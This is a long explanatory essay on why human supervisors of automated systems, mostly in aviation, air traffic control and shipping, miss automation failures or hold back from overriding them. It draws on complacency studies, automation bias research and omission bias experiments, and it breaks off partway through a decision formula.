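# Automation complacency and the reluctance of human controllers to intervene in automated systems

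## What does it mean to supervise an automated system?

Supervisory control is work in which a machine performs a task while a person monitors it and can take over. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, and so do operators in power stations and chemical plants and crews on the bridges of large ships. The person is supposed to step in when the machine goes wrong but often does not, either because they fail to notice the fault or because they notice it and hold back. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined both failures for decades, most closely in aviation.

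A NASA simulation of future air traffic control gives a small example of the choice a supervisor faces. *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, by Hunt, Homola and colleagues, describes controllers who were given twice the traffic their airspace can handle today, along with software that detected converging aircraft and sent instructions straight to the cockpit. The software displayed the turn it had calculated three minutes before two aircraft would come too close. At two minutes it sent the turn, unless the controller had typed a command to block it. In one run the software flagged a pair of aircraft, one of them climbing, and the controller blocked all messages to both, though the planned turn still appeared on the screen. The controller, apparently confident that the climbing aircraft would get past in time, left both alone and worked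 on another problem in the sector, and the warning went away. If the controller had misjudged the climb, about two minutes would have remained to fix it by hand.

Control centres divide the sky into sectors. The controllers of a sector follow its traffic on a radar display, project the flight paths forward, and tell pilots to change height, heading or speed when two paths run too close together. *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, by Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues, describes the job in cruise airspace as ensuring a minimum separation under all circumstances. The usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and two aircraft need to meet only one of these. A loss of separation occurs when they meet neither, which uses up the margin that prevents a collision but is not itself a collision. Controllers call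 a predicted loss of separation a conflict. A false alert, such as the one in the NASA run, is a warning of a conflict that would not have happened even if nobody had acted.

### Watching instead of doing

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes ten levels of automation, a scale developed from the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one action, at level five it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. At level ten it acts without regard to the person. The NASA software worked at level six when it sent its last-minute turns. A level-six system goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a level-five system waits for approval.

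Someone who does a task by hand learns the state of the system while working on it, whereas a supervisor has to make a separate effort to find it out. The National Research Council cites fairly strong evidence that people are less aware of changes another agent makes than of changes they make themselves, and warns that displaying what the automation is doing will not be enough to correct this.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, quote the standard description of a supervisor's job, which is to watch displays, make small adjustments and decide when automatic control has stopped being satisfactory. They object that the word "satisfactory" hides the difficulty of that decision. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly in the traffic, but the software may be about to handle it well. The supervisor has reason to step in only if the software is handling the anomaly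 badly, or soon will be. The controller in the simulation therefore had to judge both the aircraft and the software's plan for them. Waiting gives the controller better evidence for that judgement but less time to act on it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why this job is harder than it looks is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator usually still has to watch that the machine is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

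Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator then has to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

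Knowledge also fades without use. People more readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor with a minute to act does not have that time. Early automated plants managed because their supervisors had once done the work manually, but later supervisors would not have that experience.

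The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system. Drawing on studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that no person can check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make these decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. Bainbridge calls the task impossible, since the operator can only judge whether the output looks acceptable, using the same human judgement that the computer was brought in to replace.

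Automation removes the easy parts of the work and makes the hard parts harder. The most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Strauch, whose 2017 tribute to Bainbridge reuses the title *Ironies of Automation*, finds the pattern in later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the limit on how hard the system could steer. They then handed the watch to the second mate, who did not know about these settings. The ship began to turn more and more sharply. The mate switched to manual steering, but the mate's corrections made each swing larger than the last, almost exactly as Bainbridge had predicted. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

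"Impossible" is still too strong as a general verdict. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies, and some of those are evidence against it. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of US regulators, industry and researchers, reviewed accidents, incidents and normal flights and found that pilots frequently head off safety risks and manage equipment faults successfully. It also found weaknesses in how pilots handle the aircraft after a switch from automatic to manual control, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. The size of the effect is less certain in air traffic control. The National Research Council has little doubt that unused skills decay, but says that the rate for controllers is not well known,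 and that software which predicts conflicts might make them better at solving conflicts but worse at spotting them.

### Complacency, automation bias and reluctance

A supervisor who does nothing while a machine goes wrong may be in one of several states of mind, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant, so the supervisor misses its failures or catches them late. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty off Nantucket is a standard example. According to the National Research Council, the satellite navigation system failed silently because of a sensor problem and slowly took the ship off course. The crew did not monitor other sources of position information that would have revealed the drift. Experimenters have produced similar lapses in the laboratory.

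Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act because it gives no alert, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Three quarters of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

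Reluctance to intervene means holding back from overriding a machine despite suspecting or knowing that it is wrong. Dekker and Woods describe supervisors of newly automated lines in 1970s steel plants, who could see little of what the controls were doing and did not know how a manual correction would interact with one the system might already be making. They often let anomalies escalate. This uncertainty is one reason to hold back. Another may be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

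All of these look the same from outside, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group combines two of them in its finding that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. But they need different remedies. A louder alarm may help a crew that has stopped looking, but it does much less for a steel-plant supervisor who is already watching the problem.

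Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults it. Their example is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a computer aid. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the aid raised errors of commission (doing the wrong thing) by 65.8 per cent compared with working unaided, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. They regard weak bias as a form of negligence and acknowledge that it overlaps with complacency.

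In strong automation bias, a person sees evidence that contradicts the system and disregards it. For example, 28 pathology experts in one study estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved the answer in 29 cases and turned a correct judgement into an error in 38.

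A sceptic could reply that these experts may have been unsure of themselves, and that it is sensible to defer to a good instrument when unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income. The officer knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such people, but defers to it anyway. This example is persuasive because the officer ignores a specific reason for doubt. The pathology figures are weaker support because they group the switches by outcome, which a pathologist could not know when deciding whether to switch. A trust game gives cleaner evidence. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent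 cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

Strong bias, in which a person comes to give the machine's answer more weight, also differs from reluctance, in which the person still doubts the machine but goes along with it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment software was not particularly reliable for predicting future behaviour but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. The authors decline to call this automation bias and attribute it to the institution's incentives.

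### Two ways to be wrong

The examples so far all concern people who should have done more, but a supervisor can also do too much. The automation can be right or wrong, and the supervisor can override it or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Supervisor leaves it alone | Supervisor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation would produce the better result** | Justified reliance | Wrong intervention |
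| **Automation is producing a bad result** | Missed intervention | Justified intervention |

The crew of the Royal Majesty missed an intervention. The controller in the NASA simulation made a justified one, which spared two aircraft a needless manoeuvre in crowded airspace. If the climbing aircraft had levelled off early, the same keystrokes would have been a wrong intervention.

The second mate on the heeling cruise ship doesn't fit the table well, because Strauch considers the decision to disengage the automatic steering appropriate, yet the outcome was still terrible. In the table, the choice to override is rated as if the person can do the job afterwards. In practice, a supervisor has to compare what the machine will probably do with what he or she can manage by hand at that moment, with whatever skill is left.

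It is also hard to tell afterwards which category an event belongs in, because once someone overrides a machine, nobody can see what it would have done. Dekker and Woods point out that early interventions destroy the evidence of whether they were necessary, which makes it difficult for supervisors to learn from them. Most safety records also describe events that went badly, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found very few data sources on pilots and controllers who successfully averted trouble. The number of failures in accident files is therefore a poor guide to how often people intervene well.

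In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for the habits behind the two errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Misuse tends to lead to missed interventions, while disuse can lead to wrong ones or keep people from switching on a useful system at all. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that operators often do both. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) discusses the Royal Majesty alongside paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

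Disuse of an automated system can be a reasonable response to false alarms. Suppose, using the National Research Council's figures, that one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a warning system catches 999 of every 1,000 hazards but sounds falsely in 5.9 per cent of safe situations. In 100,000 situations there will be 100 hazards, nearly all of which set off the alarm, and about 5,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in sixty is real. An operator who learns from experience will begin to discount the system, even though it almost never misses a hazard, and will sooner or later discount a real alarm. Pilots had a similar experience with early ground proximity warnings, which gave so many false alarms that crews were tempted to ignore genuine ones.

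The National Research Council recommends that operators' trust in automation match what it can do, and adds that operators must also judge their own manual skill correctly. Each judgement affects the other. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an aviation safety reference page, describes pilots who feel fully confident only with every automatic system running. They are reluctant to switch any system off, and when one fails they tend to keep relying on the others instead of flying by hand. Their doubts about their manual flying may be accurate, since they have had so little practice.

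## Why do supervisors miss automation failures?

Supervisors who miss a failure are often busy with something else. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to NASA's aviation safety database. The most common lapse of awareness was a failure to monitor, most often because the person was busy with another task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts a case from 1972. The crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly lost height and crashed in clear weather.

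### Competition for attention

A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributes complacency to how supervisors divide their attention. Supervisors usually have to do manual tasks as well as watch a machine, and both draw on the same limited attention. A manual task soon goes wrong if nobody does it, while an automated task seems to need no help, so supervisors gradually give more attention to the manual work. If the machine is reliable, this usually does no harm. Each uneventful period gives them another reason to check the machine less often, and the habit grows until the machine fails. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) follow this account in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, naming the machine's reliability, supervisors' trust in it and their workload as the main influences on how much they monitor it.

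The account draws heavily on an earlier experiment, which provided the first evidence that complacency affects performance. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 non-pilots complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

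The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the routine missed than those with changing reliability. Gouraud and colleagues report that participants who did all three jobs by hand caught more than 70 per cent of malfunctions, and that this rate fell substantially once the routine took over the monitoring.

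When monitoring was their only job, people caught the misses very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This is the best evidence for the attentional account. If the displays had been hard to read, or if people had believed whatever the routine indicated, they should have done badly in this condition too. The result for constant reliability is more surprising because it includes people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that people can become less vigilant when automation is consistent, even if it performs badly.

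Eye-tracking studies support the same explanation. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who miss automation failures look less at the part of the screen that would reveal them. Two research teams tried to solve this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it. The move did not help, which suggests people can have a display in front of them without attending to it.

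Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, but Merritt and colleagues report that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices. Gawron describes a related experiment in which people could choose whether to let an automatic system do part of their task. When the system began to fail, a third of the pilots who took part kept using it throughout the failure.

### Missing a prompt and following a wrong one

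*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people working with and without a computer aid. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had no prompts to wait for, missed 0.18.

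Too much trust in the aid does not explain this gap. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students still relied on the aid to monitor the gauges, although if anything they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

Skitka calls these misses omission errors, which happen when people fail to notice a problem because an aid has not detected it. People make a commission error when they follow an aid's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

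Students who had the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others, because they did much better on the events that the aid announced correctly. Whether this gain outweighs the additional misses depends on which events people miss, since five extra correct responses would not make up for one missed engine failure.

The engine-fire study described earlier is the classic example of professional pilots making a commission error. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper checklist.

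*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two designs that NASA built for its simulator. One required the crew to confirm each item by hand. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically, so the crew could read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of the instruments. Mosier and colleagues conclude that this discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. They conclude the same about having crews perform the steps from memory, without a computer. In both cases, the procedure runs more smoothly and the crew has less reason to look at the engine.

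With the automated checklist, 75 per cent of pilots chose the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent with the traditional one, but these figures probably come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews with three types of checklist. The engine fire was likely part of the same set of simulated flights, given the shared authors and design. If so, an even split would put four crews in each group, and the difference would be between three crews and one. Skitka's experiment is better evidence that people follow wrong instructions from an aid, although its participants were students with little at stake.

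Pilots can also look at the right display and still miss the problem. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many, if not most, errors of judgement in modern cockpits are failures to notice that one piece of displayed information does not fit with the rest. Early pilots judged height and distance by looking out of the window, and experienced pilots could do this almost at a glance. Checking whether several electronic displays agree takes slower, deliberate reasoning.

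Mosier's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently wanted the aircraft to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode, in which their setting of "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the unit appeared only on the selection button, not on the display. A pilot who glanced at the display would have seen roughly the expected number, and had to compare it with the mode or the actual rate of descent to find the error.

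### Controllers who only watch

Air traffic controllers normally look for conflicts themselves. Several researchers have tested how controllers perform when they watch traffic without directing it, or when software looks for conflicts for them. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers passively watched recorded traffic and were poor at detecting conflicts. In a similar test by Willems and Truitt, passive controllers took longer to answer questions about the traffic and remembered less of it as it grew heavier.

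Metzger and Parasuraman studied controllers using an automated aid that predicted conflicts, in two simulations published in 2005. Experienced controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Gouraud and colleagues cite this work as part of their evidence that people look less at raw information, such as the radar picture, when automation interprets it for them.

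NASA went further in a May 2015 simulation by removing the job of detection in one of two conditions. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes how eight retired controllers, with an average of about 25 years' experience, each worked alone on one sector of high-altitude airspace. In one condition, they searched for conflicts as they would today and typed an entry when they found one. In the other, the screen showed no aircraft until software detected a conflict. It then showed all the traffic, with the two converging aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to work out a solution.

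Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59 per cent of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49 per cent when the software had found it. The gap was slightly larger in heavier traffic, at 64 per cent against 51. A plausible reason is that controllers who search for conflicts also learn about the surrounding traffic, which they need to understand to choose a safe manoeuvre.

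*How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, a second analysis of the same simulation by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, weakens this result. It covered only the 60-minute runs and left out the 20-minute ones, and the gap almost disappeared, at 53 per cent against 51. In the longer runs, the controllers who relied on the software even responded faster on average, at about 45 seconds against 68, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that searching for conflicts for a full hour may have tired the controllers.

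The timing was also imperfect. A controller who found a conflict might think about it before typing the entry that started the clock, which would make the response look faster than it was. With the software, the clock started when the aircraft appeared. The controllers also noted that the labels could be cluttered at that moment because nobody could arrange them while the screen was blank.

Controllers' answers to questions about the traffic showed only a small loss of awareness when software searched for conflicts. They answered between 70 and 78 per cent correctly in every condition, but took about one second longer with the software. They also rated their workload lower with it. The software had a clearer effect on how they solved conflicts. They tended to fix each conflict soon after it appeared, but when they had found it themselves, they sometimes waited so that they could fit the instruction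 into a larger plan for the sector.

This simulation tested how well a person can take over after a correct alarm. Experienced controllers did this fairly well when the display identified the two aircraft and they usually had more than three minutes to act. The simulation could not test complacency directly, because a controller with a blank screen cannot catch a conflict that the software misses. The Metzger and Parasuraman result is more worrying because the alarm itself failed in that study.

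### Mind wandering

People in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions were only half an hour long. Bainbridge wrote that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Many supervisors watch for much longer, and real failures are much rarer than experimental ones. Gouraud and colleagues cite research showing that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours.

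Supervisors lose some of their attention to mind wandering, the psychological term for thoughts unrelated to the task. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, people's minds wandered 24 to 60 per cent of the time. Minds wander more as time goes on and when a task is monotonous, easy or familiar, as supervising a reliable machine often is.

Casner and Schooler tested the idea with pilots flying an airport approach in a simulator. At set times, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the pilots had no need to interact with the system, their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation. Automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters instead.

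Mind wandering takes up time and dulls both perception and understanding. While their minds wander, people respond less to what happens around them, and recordings of their brain activity show a pattern that researchers associate with the suppression of sights and sounds. Gouraud and colleagues describe a model in which one lapse makes the next more likely: a person who misses some information understands the situation less well, so new events make less sense and hold the attention less well, and the mind wanders again.

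It is unclear whether complacency causes mind wandering or the reverse, and Gouraud and colleagues leave the question open. A supervisor who trusts a machine may feel free to think about other things, but a supervisor whose mind has already wandered may also settle for less reassurance that the machine is working. Existing studies mostly show that complacency and mind wandering occur under similar conditions.

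Some people seem more prone to both. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Students who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at noticing failures. They also tended to be more easily bored and to report more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs.

The questionnaire they used mostly asks how far people trust machines such as cash dispensers. Merritt and colleagues think it should ask about monitoring instead, because people under pressure may stop checking a machine they do not trust. They gave new questions to 475 people online. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check a machine in imagined situations, while attitudes to using automation to reduce workload did not. Nobody in this survey monitored a real machine, so it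 cannot show who would miss a failure.

### When is it a mistake not to check?

A supervisor who constantly watched one reliable machine would neglect everything else. Moray and Inagaki therefore object that checking such a machine rarely can be rational, and that even a supervisor who checks exactly as often as they should will sometimes miss a failure. Calling someone complacent requires knowing how often they should have checked. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the missed failure is both the evidence of complacency and what complacency is supposed to explain. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that some researchers now compare people's monitoring with an optimal rate.

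A simple calculation shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose a machine fails once every 100 hours on average. Each check costs 1 unit, because it takes attention from other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs 120 units. A supervisor who checks every *T* minutes makes 60/*T* checks an hour. If a failure occurs, it will on average have lasted *T*/2 minutes when the supervisor finds it. The expected cost per hour is therefore:

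60/*T* + (1/100) × (*T*/2) × 120 = 60/*T* + 0.6*T*

| Time between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Expected cost of unnoticed failures per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 1.2 | 31.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 minutes | 1.2 | 30 | 31.2 |

The best interval between checks is ten minutes. Checking every two minutes is as wasteful as checking every 50 minutes, but only a supervisor who checks too rarely is likely to be accused of complacency.

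Now suppose that engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, so that it fails once every 10,000 hours. The best interval between checks grows with the square root of this improvement, from 10 minutes to 100, and the total cost falls from 12 units an hour to 1.2. But each failure now goes unnoticed for an average of 50 minutes instead of five. An investigator who looked only at that failure would see a supervisor who had ignored the machine for most of an hour, even though the supervisor was following the best schedule.

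The harm from a missed failure matters as much as the failure rate. If each minute of unnoticed failure also did 100 times as much harm, the best interval would return to ten minutes. High reliability alone is therefore a poor reason not to check a system that could kill people. The calculation also assumes that a late discovery still does some good. If a failure becomes irreversible after two minutes, checks every ten minutes will usually come too late, so the supervisor needs an alarm or a different task.

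Moray and Inagaki are right about what the word "complacency" requires, but their objection does not explain all of the evidence. If people check less in order to do other work, they should do that work better. Skitka's students were no better at the tracking task when they had the aid, even though it spared them much of the effort of watching the gauges. In Prinzel and colleagues' experiment, students with high complacency scores did worse at both monitoring and manual tracking. Casner and Schooler's pilots did not use their spare attention to plan the flight.

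People respond to reliability roughly as the objection predicts. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand, but this alone does not prove that they checked too little, because checking is less valuable when a machine catches some of the problems. It is also hard to say how often Skitka's students should have looked at the gauges, because they took part for course credit and a missed gauge harmed nobody.

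In their work on automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues (2026) treat the failure to consult contrary evidence as a form of negligence. This charge is fair when the supervisor could check the evidence at a glance and a mistake could injure someone. It is much less fair when a supervisor has hundreds of outputs to review, almost all of them correct, because checking one means neglecting others.

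Supervisors also have little chance of learning from experience how often to check. Gouraud and colleagues note that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. A supervisor would check such a system for a whole career and find nothing wrong. The same would be true of a system that fails ten times as often, so the supervisor couldn't tell the two apart.

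## Why might a supervisor who sees a problem still hold back?

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to decide whether to act on it. Either choice can end badly, but omission bias may make the supervisor more likely to do nothing. Psychologists first measured this bias in situations that did not involve machines.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who is about to play a much better opponent in a final. John knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it without prompting and John says nothing. Either way, the opponent gets a stomach ache, as John hopes, and John wins. Thirty-seven students thought the silence was less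 bad than the recommendation, and only one thought an omission was worse.

The students might have assumed that John wanted the illness more in the first ending. To test this, a second experiment had John about to recommend the dressing when the opponent ordered it. Of the 33 people who thought John's intention was the same in both endings, ten still considered the recommendation more immoral than the silence, and none considered the silence more immoral. The bias was less common than in the first experiment.

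In another experiment, 48 people imagined having to decide whether to treat an infection. The infection carried a 20 per cent risk of brain damage. Treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent risk of causing the same damage. In 19 of 144 comparisons, people rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the experimenters swapped the risks, people favoured treatment, now the riskier option, in only three of 144. Most people preferred the lower risk, but a minority accepted a higher one to avoid causing the damage themselves. One wrote that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

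In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), participants imagined a flu that would kill ten in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children through side effects. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below ten per 10,000. In one group of 20 people, the average answer was about 5.5.

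Some of those people may just have picked a number near the middle of the scale. A comparison within the same experiment is more convincing. The average rose to about 7.1 when the deaths among vaccinated children would result from the vaccine failing to protect them rather than from its side effects. Death is equally bad for the child in both cases, but the parent's decision to vaccinate causes it only when the child dies from side effects.

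It is unclear how common omission bias is. Ritov and Baron (1990) wrote that most participants in their study and in the work by Spranca's team showed no bias. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes most participants in the vaccination study as reluctant and reports that some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all, so people differ widely.

Later studies support the effect on moral judgement more clearly than the effect on behaviour. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that people judged omissions less wrong and less deserving of punishment for every kind of offence in its first experiment, from littering to theft. But Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show omission bias. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports no omission effect in how generously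 people behaved in a laboratory experiment. It also cites a study in which people could leave a selfish division of money in place by doing nothing, although a better option was available. They did so more often when somebody else could punish them, which suggests that people sometimes choose inaction because they expect others to judge it more leniently.

### Regret and causation

People also expect to regret an action more than a failure to act. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had made the same profit. One had switched shares but would have earned more by keeping the old ones, while the other had kept the same shares but would have earned more by switching. Forty-two students thought the investor who hadn't switched would feel better. When both investors had instead ended up with the better outcome, a small majority expected the one who had switched to feel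 happier, but this difference could have been due to chance.

One explanation is that people who act can easily imagine what would have happened if they had done nothing, and they compare the result with that. After doing nothing, they are less likely to think of the action they could have taken. So a supervisor whose override goes wrong can easily imagine having left the machine alone.

Many people also believe that they do not cause what they merely allow. In the tennis experiment, 26 students showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John played a greater part in causing the illness by recommending the dressing, and that this justified their judgement.

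Some people judge inaction partly by whether the harm would have happened if the person had not been there. Spranca and colleagues described a soldier who wants to miss a radio message ordering a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it. In another, the soldier is accidentally blocking the antenna and does not move. The soldier does nothing in both versions, but 14 of 27 people thought the second was worse. In the second version, unlike the first, the message would have arrived if the soldier had been elsewhere.

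Although their employer put them in the control room to prevent the machine's mistakes, supervisors could make the same excuse for holding back, that the mistake would have happened even if no one had been there.

Ritov and Baron argue that the preference for inaction is a moral mistake when the consequences are known. Suppose a person must either kill five people or let ten die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in it is twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, and would prefer the person to act. The argument is persuasive when the same people face both risks, as passengers on a single aircraft do. It is harder to apply when an action protects some people by endangering others. A controller who turns one aircraft away from a conflict may send it towards a third aircraft whose passengers had been safe.

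### Why an override counts as an act

A machine that is already running continues unless the supervisor acts, so its course becomes the default. This is true even when the override keeps everything else as it was. In the NASA simulation described earlier, to keep two aircraft on their existing paths, the controller had to type a command that stopped the software from turning one of them.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated acting from changing the status quo. In one of their stories, an investment manager proposes to switch a client's shares. Frank does not object and ends up with new shares, while Henry objects and keeps the old ones. Both miss out on the same amount of money. Fourteen of 20 people usually thought the person in Henry's position would feel worse, even though Henry had kept things as they were, and four usually thought the opposite.

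In a second experiment, 50 people chose between options of roughly equal value. The experimenters varied which option required action and which was the status quo. When people's choices changed depending on which option required action, 72 per cent of the changes favoured inaction. When their choices changed depending on which option was the status quo, only 51 per cent of the changes favoured the status quo. Baron and Ritov later acknowledged that another researcher had found a separate preference for the status quo, so supervisors may also be reluctant to disturb a familiar arrangement.

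Researchers discussing overrides often merge the choice between acting and doing nothing with the choice between departing from the machine and following it. These choices differ because doing nothing blocks the machine's proposed action under level-five automation, which waits for approval, but lets it go ahead under level-six automation, which allows only a veto.

| | Supervisor follows the machine | Supervisor departs from the machine |
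|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor acts** | Approves a level-five plan | Vetoes a level-six plan |
| **Supervisor does nothing** | Lets a level-six plan go ahead | Leaves a level-five plan unapproved |

Omission bias should make people too slow to stop a bad level-six plan, which runs unless they veto it, and too slow to approve a good level-five plan, which waits for their approval. A fear of contradicting the machine would instead make people accept bad plans from both systems. Someone who rejects a machine's advice may not be choosing between acting and not acting. A doctor, for example, acts whether she prescribes the drug a computer suggests or a different one.

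In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people to imagine being a new employee who could get help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and who had seen which one colleagues normally used. Each participant then read which one they had chosen, and that the client disliked the resulting report. Going against normal practice raised regret by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Both options involved acting, so omission bias cannot explain this increase.

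Using the AI tool raised regret by much more, about 0.89 points. Even when AI was the normal choice at the firm, people who used it reported more regret than those who went against the norm and asked the analyst. So following a machine is not always more comfortable. But some people who asked the analyst blamed the analyst for the result, whereas a supervisor who overrides a machine alone has nobody else to blame.

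### When is the machine doubtful enough to override?

A simple calculation shows how blame could change a supervisor's decision. Let p be the probability that the automation is wrong. A missed intervention does harm H_o, where the "o" stands for omission, and a wrong intervention does harm H_c, where the "c" stands for commission. Assume for now that an override always works when the machine is wrong. Leaving the machine alone then has an expected harm of p × H_o, and overriding it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H_c. The supervisor should intervene when the first is larger, which means when:

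p > H_c / (H_c + H_o)

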